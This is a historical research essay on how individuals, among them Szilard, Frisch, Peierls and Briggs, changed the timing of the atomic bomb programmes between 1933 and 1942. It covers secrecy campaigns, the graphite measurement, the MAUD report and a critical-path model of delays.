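# How individual decision-makers can change the timeline of a transformative technology: evidence from the atomic bomb programmes

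## What a bomb required, and what it means for one person to change its date

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later it dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. The bombs came from the Manhattan Project, which the US Army began in 1942 and Britain and Canada joined. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had wartime programmes, but none produced a weapon before the war ended. The Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949.

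In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) argued that individuals substantially influenced the bomb's development and use. In his account, they may have moved the date of a working bomb "by up to a year or more", and they changed both the chance that a national programme would succeed and how the bomb was used. He wrote the study for people thinking about later technologies, such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. Ord does not claim to prove this influence, since nobody can rerun the war, and he calls the details of his cases "suggestive". He lists sixteen influential people and concedes that the list leans towards those who happened to have large effects.

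A year was a long time in this war. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first bomb test, and Japan surrendered a month after it. A bomb ready a year earlier would have come while the Allies were still fighting in Normandy, and one ready a year later would probably have come in peacetime.

### Fission and the two routes

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938 the Berlin radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy each split released. The discovery could have come sooner. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had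 produced fission in 1934 without recognising it.

A single splitting uranium nucleus releases very little energy by everyday standards, but it also throws out neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. A reactor holds this reaction steady to produce heat, but if the reaction is left to grow, it causes an explosion. Neutrons that escape through the surface of the material can't split more nuclei, so the reaction dies out in a small lump. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which the reaction keeps itself going.

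Ordinary uranium will not explode. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7% is the slightly lighter uranium-235, which can. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning either fairly pure uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which people have to make.

The uranium route requires enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. This is difficult because the two kinds of uranium are chemically identical. A plant can exploit only their mass difference of a little over 1%, so each pass through the machinery raises the share very little. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, point out that a third of the whole effort goes into lifting the share from 0.7% to just 3%. The bomb itself is comparatively simple. An explosive charge drives one piece of uranium along a gun barrel into another.

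The hard part of the plutonium route is the last step, designing the bomb. A reactor can run on natural uranium if a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons so that more of them cause fission. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, it can be separated from the uranium chemically, which is much easier than enrichment. But plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. The Americans had to use implosion instead, an exceptionally difficult method that compresses the core with explosives.

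Ord sorts the work into "insight", where a very talented person can produce sudden progress, and "grind", which advances with more money and labour. Enrichment was mostly grind, while implosion needed a lot of insight. Individuals matter to grind as well as insight, because somebody has to commit the money for it and somebody has to organise it.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Of that, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, and $390 million to the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs and which dominates most accounts of the project, received $74 million, or 4%. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that almost three-quarters of the money went on construction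 rather than operation.

Producing the fissile material took up most of the schedule. Work on the Hanford and Oak Ridge sites began in February 1943. The first Hanford plutonium reached Los Alamos two years later, and Oak Ridge needed until the summer of 1945 to produce enough uranium for a single bomb. The plutonium bomb was first tested just over five months after that first delivery, though the designers had been at work since 1943.

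Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of science. He thinks Germany failed far more because it never came near the industrial stage than because of any gap in its scientists' understanding. If he is right, the people best placed to change the bomb's date were those who decided when to build the factories, which factories to build, and how hard to push the project.

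### Which steps had alternatives

Ord sets out the requirements in a diagram in which some groups of steps are all necessary and others are alternatives, where any one will do. Put into words, it comes to this:

- A bomb needed the concepts of fission and the chain reaction, a major political commitment, and at least one of the two routes.
- The uranium route needed the idea of a bomb that works with fast neutrons (with slow ones, the uranium blows itself apart before much of it has split), a supply of natural uranium, at least one method of enrichment, and a gun-type bomb.
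- The plutonium route needed the idea of a plutonium bomb, an efficient reactor layout, a working reactor with either graphite or heavy water, chemical separation, and an implosion bomb.

He also grades the steps by difficulty, judging by how long each took and how many national programmes failed at it. The easiest steps are ones that almost any major power could manage within a year. The hardest required "many years of world scientific enquiry" or the largest industrial project anyone had ever undertaken.

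Every path to a bomb in the diagram requires political commitment. Anyone who sped up or delayed a government's decision therefore affected both routes, while an engineer who improved one enrichment method affected only one branch of one route.

The diagram has limits, some of which Ord mentions. It leaves out the order of the steps and how long they took, so it cannot give a date. It also shows some methods as alternatives when they could not fully replace one another. Thermal diffusion, one of the enrichment methods, could not reach weapons grade by itself, and late in the war the Americans began to run their enrichment plants in series, with one plant's product feeding the next. From then on, a failure at one plant would have slowed the uranium bomb, even though the diagram shows other ways to enrich uranium.

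### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs, to oversee American fission research |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculate that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235 |
| February 1941 | Chemists at Berkeley, California, identify plutonium |
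| July 1941 | The British MAUD report concludes that a uranium bomb is possible during the war |
| October 1941 | Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, takes the MAUD findings to Roosevelt |
| September 1942 | Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes charge of the Manhattan Project and secures top priority for it |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor |
| July 1944 | Los Alamos gives up on a plutonium gun and turns to implosion |
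| 16 July 1945 | First test, of a plutonium bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | A uranium bomb destroys Hiroshima; a plutonium bomb hits Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test |

The national programmes, in a line each:

- United States: a small, slow effort from 1939, then from late 1942 by far the largest of all.
- Britain: the best early theory, but no industry to spare in wartime; it merged its work with the American project in 1943 and tested its own bomb in 1952.
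- France: important early work on chain reactions, which the German occupation cut short in June 1940.
- Germany: secret research from 1939, from which the army withdrew in 1942; its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.
- Soviet Union: an official programme from 1939, which lost priority after the German invasion of 1941 and revived in 1943.
- Japan: about 100 researchers from 1941, held back by shortages, including a shortage of uranium.

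The United States built the first bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides that time into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the three before.

The slow middle period looks like the obvious place where a year could have been saved. Popp and colleagues doubt that the groundwork needed three years, and think a well-funded and well-organised programme could have done it much faster. Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum on whether a bomb was feasible in a few days. That seems right, but money could not have brought every step forward. Nobody had identified plutonium before February 1941, so a government that ordered full-scale plutonium factories in 1940 would have been gambling on an element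 that existed only in theory.

### Working out one person's effect

Saying that someone changed the bomb's date is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if that person had acted differently or been absent. Some historians distrust such claims. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) called it "kind of a silly question" whether the bomb would have come at a different time if Albert Einstein had never been born, because history is a chaotic system and nobody can change one variable and know the result.

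The objection is a good one against imagining that Einstein was never born, because that would also remove so much of twentieth-century physics. It has less force if we leave everything as it was up to a particular act, remove only that act, and ask who else would have done the same thing, and when. That other person (or event) is the substitute, and there is often some evidence about substitutes. When news of fission got out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, but by 1939 someone else would soon have thought of it without him.

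Other steps had no substitute so readily available. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that a reactor runs best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator. According to Ord, German scientists first tried a lattice in February 1945. In America, Fermi was working on the same problem and had independently rejected the uniform mixture, so this gap of five and a half years is not a measure of how long America would have waited without Szilard. The wait for a substitute depends on who else is working on the step, so it differs from one country to another.

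Even a long wait may not delay the bomb if it affects a step off the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this path as the longest chain of steps through a project, which sets the earliest possible finishing date. Steps off the path have slack, which is the time they can slip without delaying the finish. Any delay to a step on the path moves the finish by the same amount because there is no slack to absorb it, as GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* explains.

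So suppose that the person responsible for some step had been missing. Call the wait for a substitute d, and the slack in that step s. The first s months of waiting cost nothing, and only the rest delays the route:

delay to the route = max(0, d − s)

A country with several routes to a bomb needs only one of them to work. It therefore gets its first weapon on the earliest finishing date among those routes, after adding any delay to each.

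In an invented example, a country is following two routes to a bomb. Route A is due to finish in month 40 and route B in month 43.

| Who is missing | Wait (d) | Slack (s) | Route A finishes | Route B finishes | Delay to first weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | month 40 | month 43 | – |
| A chemist on route A | 4 months | 5 months | month 40 | month 43 | none |
| An engineer on route A | 8 months | 2 months | month 46 | month 43 | 3 months |
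| The official who approves both routes | 8 months | none | month 48 | month 51 | 8 months |

Without the engineer, route A slips by six months, but the first weapon slips by only three because route B then finishes first. The delay would still be three months if nobody could replace the engineer. The official, like the engineer, would take eight months to replace, but losing the official delays the country's first weapon by the full eight months.

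Steps along the same chain share their slack, so two people who each look dispensable may not be dispensable together. If a chain has five months of slack and two of its chemists would each take four months to replace, losing either one causes no delay, but losing both delays the route by three months. If someone held a programme back, removing the obstruction makes the route finish sooner, but only until another chain of steps becomes the longest.

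The arithmetic also assumes that everybody else carries on as before, and they might not. The American managers had enough money to put more into whichever type of bomb was falling behind, which would have shortened some of these delays. A government with less money or less patience might have cancelled the work instead. A delay that lasts until the war is over or the funding stops is a failure, so the effect on dates that Ord describes can also become an effect on the chance of success. Judging the remaining effect he describes, on how the bomb was used, requires asking who had the authority to decide and whether another person in the same post would have decided differently.

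The first atomic explosion was the plutonium bomb test on 16 July 1945, and the uranium bomb followed on 6 August. If the plutonium route had failed completely and nothing else had changed, the first explosion would have come three weeks later. If the uranium route had failed, the date would have stayed the same. Either failure would have left the United States with fewer bombs, but the absence of someone who mattered to only one route could hardly have delayed the first one by a year. Only people who affected both routes, through the decision to build a bomb or the management of the whole project, could have delayed it that long. A missed opportunity on a single route could still have mattered that much, since finishing either route a year sooner would have brought the first bomb forward by at least eleven months.

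## Leo Szilard's letter and his campaign for secrecy, 1933–1940

Leo Szilard tried to get Britain or the United States to start work on the atomic bomb early, and to slow Germany by limiting what it could learn. He began five years before anyone knew about fission, so people often cite him as a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted on it. Katja Grace examined that reputation in a 2015 case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from artificial intelligence. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that he was right about several important things years ahead, including that a chain reaction was possible and could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. It is harder to show that his efforts achieved much.

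### The secret patent

Szilard fled the Nazis and reached England in 1933. That year he thought of the chain reaction, though he did not know which element, if any, might sustain one. He applied for a British patent on it in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that the War Office refused his request to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after Szilard had warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

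It isn't clear what Szilard wanted the patent to do. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in an interview for her case study (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014), that he thinks Szilard was looking for money and official attention, since technical and security officials had to see a secret military patent. Grace leaves the question open but concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

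The British had good reasons to ignore Szilard. He was imagining something like artificial radioactivity, not fission, and he wanted to start his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. In 1935 he also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patents for profit, and found scientific secrecy alien.

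Szilard's years of thinking about chain reactions prepared him for the news of fission in January 1939. They gave him very little scientific head start, because others saw the possibility of a chain reaction almost at once. But he already had a plan for what physicists should do about it.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Fermi approached the American government before Szilard did. In March 1939 George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University in New York, arranged for him to brief the Navy, which asked only for further news. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the project from 1945, describes the next attempt, in July, when Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Einstein. Einstein agreed to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which warned that Germany might be able to build atomic bombs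 and urged support for American research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had access to Roosevelt, took it to him in October. The German project was already accelerating by then, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes.

Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee, which consisted of Lyman Briggs as chairman, one Army officer and one Navy officer. Szilard attended the first meeting, on 21 October, and a memorandum he had written more or less served as the basis for discussion. The committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for a project that had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Columbia, where Fermi and Szilard were working, did not get a larger contract, for $40,000, until November 1940.

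Popular accounts give the letter a much larger part. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for example, says it eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein disagrees for two reasons. The first is that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and some other body would probably have taken the subject up if the Uranium Committee had not. It might have been the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into it, or the National Defense Research Committee, the wartime science agency that absorbed the Uranium Committee in June 1940.

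The United States also may not have needed the committee. By early 1941, its reports had left the leaders of American war research thinking that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. The push to build one came from Britain's MAUD report, which had nothing to do with Einstein. Wellerstein told Grace that he doubted the date of the bomb would have changed much without the letter, though he called this speculative.

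Ord, on the other hand, credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved. He grants that the government's commitment was very limited, but says it paid for some immediate experiments. His view has some merit. About $3,200 of the $6,000 paid for graphite and cadmium. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, used four tons of graphite to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The figure was encouragingly low, and in May Sachs cited it to the White House when he asked for more support. The same line of work led to the Chicago reactor of December 1942 and then to the plutonium factories at Hanford.

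Without the Uranium Committee, the wait for a substitute would probably have been less than a year, because the National Defense Research Committee was created eight months after it. The reactor builders could not get pure enough graphite until 1942, which suggests that they could have absorbed at least some of an early delay of a few months without finishing the reactor later. Even if the plutonium bomb had been delayed, the uranium bomb was only three weeks behind it. Wellerstein's conclusion therefore looks right, or nearly right, for the date of the first weapon.

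The letter's effect on which scientists worked on uranium is harder to estimate. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have drawn in several scientists who would otherwise have done different war work. If Fermi was one of them, his absence could have been a serious loss to the project. But the letter may also have caused some delay, because it put uranium research under Briggs, who later failed to pass on the MAUD report.

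The American government helped make the letter famous. Many early copies of the Smyth Report included a copy of it, and Wellerstein thinks officials deliberately exaggerated Einstein's part because the support of a well-known pacifist made the bomb easier to justify. Einstein came to regret signing, and told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb, though if Wellerstein is right, Einstein's doing nothing would have made little difference.

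### The French refusal

Szilard started his campaign for secrecy as soon as he heard about fission. The discovery was already public, but nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and he hoped to keep the answer from Germany. When he put this to Fermi, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

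Weart has reconstructed what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that some physicists in New York were thinking of withholding their results, and that he would send a cable if they agreed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. When weeks went by without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up. In mid-March they published a paper showing that fission releases neutrons.

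The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and he would accept the majority's decision. Szilard and Teller outvoted him, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

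When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the most important figure, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished, and his friends began recruiting other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist close to one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they got credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the work secret.

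The French refused because they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they needed published discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. A misleading American news story had also led them to think that a group in Washington had already published the important facts. Szilard had the idea years before anyone else, but he lacked the standing to make others act on it. Weart suggests the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

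On 7 April Joliot-Curie's team submitted an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. *Nature* published the estimate on 22 April, and it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission before the end of April.

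Weart judges that the campaign came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because even with French cooperation the plan meant sending manuscripts around four countries, and American newspapers were already discussing explosive chain reactions. German physicists could also have made the measurement themselves, although Weart notes that in early 1939 only Paris and Columbia were attempting it. Secrecy might have delayed the German programme by some months. It might also have delayed the British programme, which began with the same French paper and later spurred the Americans to act, but Szilard's scheme would at least have given the British the manuscripts.

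### Self-censorship in America

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard asked Briggs's committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a committee meeting told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

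Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper concluding that there was a strong possibility of making a reactor work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. He also persuaded Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper and asked whether to keep it secret. Turner had worked out that a reactor should produce the element later named plutonium, and that this element would undergo fission. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which gave the impression of an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

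A few weeks later, on 15 June, the same journal carried a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but hadn't seen its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist whom Szilard and Wigner had talked to at length about secrecy, was organising a system to review papers before publication. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, he circulated them to a small committee, and he told the editors which ones to withhold. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, though no law or government order required it.

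Breit might not have acted without Szilard, but by the summer of 1940 many others were ready to. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed withholding papers. Szilard's effect is clearest in the few months before that summer, when he kept particular papers out of print almost single-handedly.

Holding back Turner's paper gained little against Germany, where physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940. According to Ord, Soviet scientists learned about plutonium only in 1943, from spies, and only then found the neptunium paper, which had been public for three years. They might have overlooked Turner's paper too, though it was much more explicit. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known names had disappeared from American journals and guessed that the United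 States was working on a bomb.

### Graphite

The most consequential result that Szilard helped to suppress may have been Columbia's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A graphite reactor works only if the graphite absorbs very few of them. Physicists express absorption as a target area for each atom, in millibarns, and a smaller area means less absorption. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had predicted 3 millibarns for carbon, and in April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0.

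Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his figure for carbon's neutron absorption. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a sample of German graphite in Heidelberg and got 9.2 millibarns, attributing 7.5 of that to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor running on natural uranium. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

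Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Columbia's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord thinks that withholding it probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he gives a reason for doubt. Soviet scientists published an accurate figure in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed, although a paper with Fermi's name on it would have been harder to miss.

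Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, raise a more basic objection. They went back to the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern software. Bothe had put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. He then worked out the absorption from a standard formula:

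absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

Here N is the number of atoms in a given volume, L is the distance that the neutrons spread (about 36 centimetres), and S measures how readily carbon atoms deflect neutrons. If S is too low, the calculated absorption is too high. Bothe used 4 barns (a barn is 1,000 millibarns) for S, whereas the modern value is 4.93, so his result was about 20% too high. The Americans made almost the same mistake by using 4.1.

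Bothe's other problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so a few parts per million can ruin graphite. To isolate the effect of impurities, he burned some of the graphite and measured how strongly the ash absorbed neutrons. But much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he attributed its absorption to the carbon. Fermi had run the same test on American graphite two weeks earlier and was also puzzled to find less than half the expected absorption in the ash. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping as vapour, but a physicist at the National Carbon Company, a graphite supplier, told him that any such loss would be small. Scientists did not fully understand how the boron escaped until the 1950s.

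After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for leaving air gaps between the bricks. Park and colleagues show that this can't be right, since even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption. They also recalculated the wartime figures for German and American graphite:

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite from Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
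| Ordinary commercial American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from purer Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The same coke with extra heat treatment, for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

Bothe was therefore more or less right about the graphite that Germany could make, though wrong about carbon itself. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, and the German Army acknowledged the impurity in its February 1942 report on the uranium work. The Army still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

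The Americans made their best graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940, three months before the Columbia measurement. It then had to use dirtier coke made from coal, at a time when the German steel industry was also short of coke. Hanle and Joos found that charred sugar contained no detectable boron, but Joos proposed making only a few kilograms for tests, while the Americans ordered 250 tons of graphite for their reactor.

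The withheld figure was partly a fluke. Commercial graphite contains impurities, so the measurement should have come out higher than 3.0, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Park and colleagues think experimental errors happened to bring the first result close to the true value for pure carbon.

If Fermi had published, the Germans would have had a reason to suspect impurities about a year before Hanle found them. That might have kept graphite research going in 1940 and 1941, while the Army was still interested, but it would not have supplied the coke. Park and colleagues make the stronger case. Szilard's caution removed a small chance that Germany would build a graphite reactor, but it probably did not by itself lead Germany to choose heavy water.

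### How Grace judges the case

Grace similarly thinks Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference to what happened, because the German programme ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. She thinks the letter succeeded in alerting Roosevelt, but finds no sign that the committee it led to caused American work to speed up later.

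AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for work on AI risk, used her study to ask whether Szilard is a good example of early action against a new danger. It rates the secret patent a reasonably good example because the threat was new, other scientists showed little interest for at least five years, and there was little chance to learn by trial and error. But the group was looking for action at least fifteen years ahead of the expected danger, and the bomb arrived eleven years after the patent and six after the letter, though Szilard may have expected it to take longer.

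Wellerstein told Grace that the secrecy campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, chiefly because of the institutions that grew out of it. Self-censorship by individuals became censorship by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and finally the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set up the early forms of secrecy expected them to be temporary, and Szilard himself later argued strongly for open publication.

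## How the United States decided to build the bomb, 1940–1942

The argument that persuaded the American government to build a bomb came from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked it out in Birmingham in early 1940, and it took about nineteen months to reach Roosevelt. Vannevar Bush already had a draft of the main British report before the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant crossed the Atlantic and told the Americans about the British findings. The usual account, which blames Lyman Briggs for locking those findings in a safe and credits Oliphant with revealing them, is therefore too simple.

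### What Frisch and Peierls worked out

Most physicists who thought about a uranium bomb in 1939 expected it to need tons of uranium. Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the previous autumn, but had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). He and Frisch now estimated those quantities and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

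The true figure is about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls got it wrong because they used 10 barns for the fast-neutron fission cross section, or target area, of a uranium-235 nucleus. The modern value is 1.2 barns. With a larger target, a neutron travels a shorter distance before it splits a nucleus, so a smaller lump can sustain the reaction. Their radius was about four times too small, and because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass was nearly eighty times too small. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suspects that a measurement from Paris misled them. That measurement covered all interactions between fast neutrons and natural uranium, not just fission.

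*Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends the 10-barn figure as a reasonable choice at the time, and Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the overall analysis fundamentally sound. The mistake may even have helped, because a government that expected to enrich nearly eighty times as much uranium might have given up on the idea in 1940, even though a bomber could have carried 46 kilograms.

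The memorandum they finished in March had a short plain-language part and a technical appendix. They estimated that a bomb might equal 1,000 tons of dynamite and suggested keeping the uranium in two pieces until the moment of firing. They warned that radioactive fallout would kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". But if Germany was building such a bomb, they saw no defence except the threat to reply with another.

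### Why the Americans missed it

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) pointed out that all the theoretical data were already published, so the Germans might have had the same idea. The Americans could have had it too. In 1939 Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, had measured how often fast neutrons split natural uranium. Some of his neutrons had too little energy to split uranium-238, so nearly all the fission they caused must have come from the 0.7% that was uranium-235. His figure of 3 millibarns for natural uranium therefore implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. That was too low, but anyone could have put it into Peierls's formula for critical mass.

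Tuve joined Briggs's Uranium Committee in June 1940, but the committee still did not pursue the idea. According to Ord, the American programme assumed that a bomb would use slow neutrons and did not consider fast ones for two years, until the British explained the mistake. He thinks the Soviet programme was the only other one that definitely worked out the need for fast neutrons.

Ord's account needs qualifying, because some American physicists evidently had the idea of a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb by the time Oliphant visited in 1941, though it had not entered the official assessments. Roff (2019) reports in *Making the Jitterbug Work* that Oliphant complained after the trip that Fermi had discussed such bombs in detail at an open scientific meeting.

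The most likely reason is that the Americans came to the subject through reactors. Fermi and Szilard wanted a chain reaction in natural uranium, which needs slow neutrons. By April 1940 physicists had also established that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which must have made them associate that isotope even more with slow neutrons. Separating it looked so expensive that there seemed little point in asking what a pure lump would do, though Frisch and Peierls did ask.

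### How the MAUD committee turned it into a plan

Oliphant, the head of the Birmingham physics department, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked George Thomson to form a group to study it, and this group became the MAUD committee. Lee (2022), in *Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?*, notes that Tizard told the War Cabinet there was very little chance of anything of real military significance. Frisch and Peierls, who had written the memorandum, could not sit on the committee because they were refugees, but Thomson used them as consultants. They had been free to work on uranium because the authorities thought it less sensitive than radar.

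James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron in 1932, knew Tuve's paper and saw that 10 barns must be much too high. He also guessed that Tuve's figure was too low, because the nucleus itself has an area of about 1.7 barns. He and Frisch set out to measure the real value with Liverpool's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. By March 1941 Peierls thought they had "sufficient proof". Oliphant was gloomier, and told Peierls that nobody would pay for a large scheme until somebody had seen the heat from a chain reaction.

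He was wrong about that. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It estimated the critical mass at about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, split by fast neutrons, and thought a bomb that existing aircraft could carry might be ready in about two years. To enrich the uranium, it proposed gaseous diffusion on a massive scale, pumping a uranium gas through fine barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly faster.

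The committee's engineering plan was too optimistic and too narrow. The first bombs took four years rather than the predicted two. The committee rejected plutonium, thermal diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the centrifuge, but the Americans later used all of these except the centrifuge. Still, the plan described a specific weapon and a way to make it, and Bush and Roosevelt respected the scientists on the committee. Churchill approved a British programme at the end of August, although he said he was "quite content with the existing explosives".

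### Briggs's committee

Briggs ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. His committee first met in October 1939 and did not meet again until late April 1940. By then its members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They seem to have agreed that American research should go faster, but they made no definite recommendations because they wanted Columbia's measurement on carbon first. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes the committee as willing to move only on a small scale, a step or two at a time.

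On 15 June 1940 a group of physicists whom Briggs had called together recommended spending about $140,000 on experiments with uranium and graphite. The recommendation had to wait until Bush had organised the National Defense Research Committee, which had just taken over Briggs's committee. Columbia's $40,000 contract that November covered less than a third of the recommended sum.

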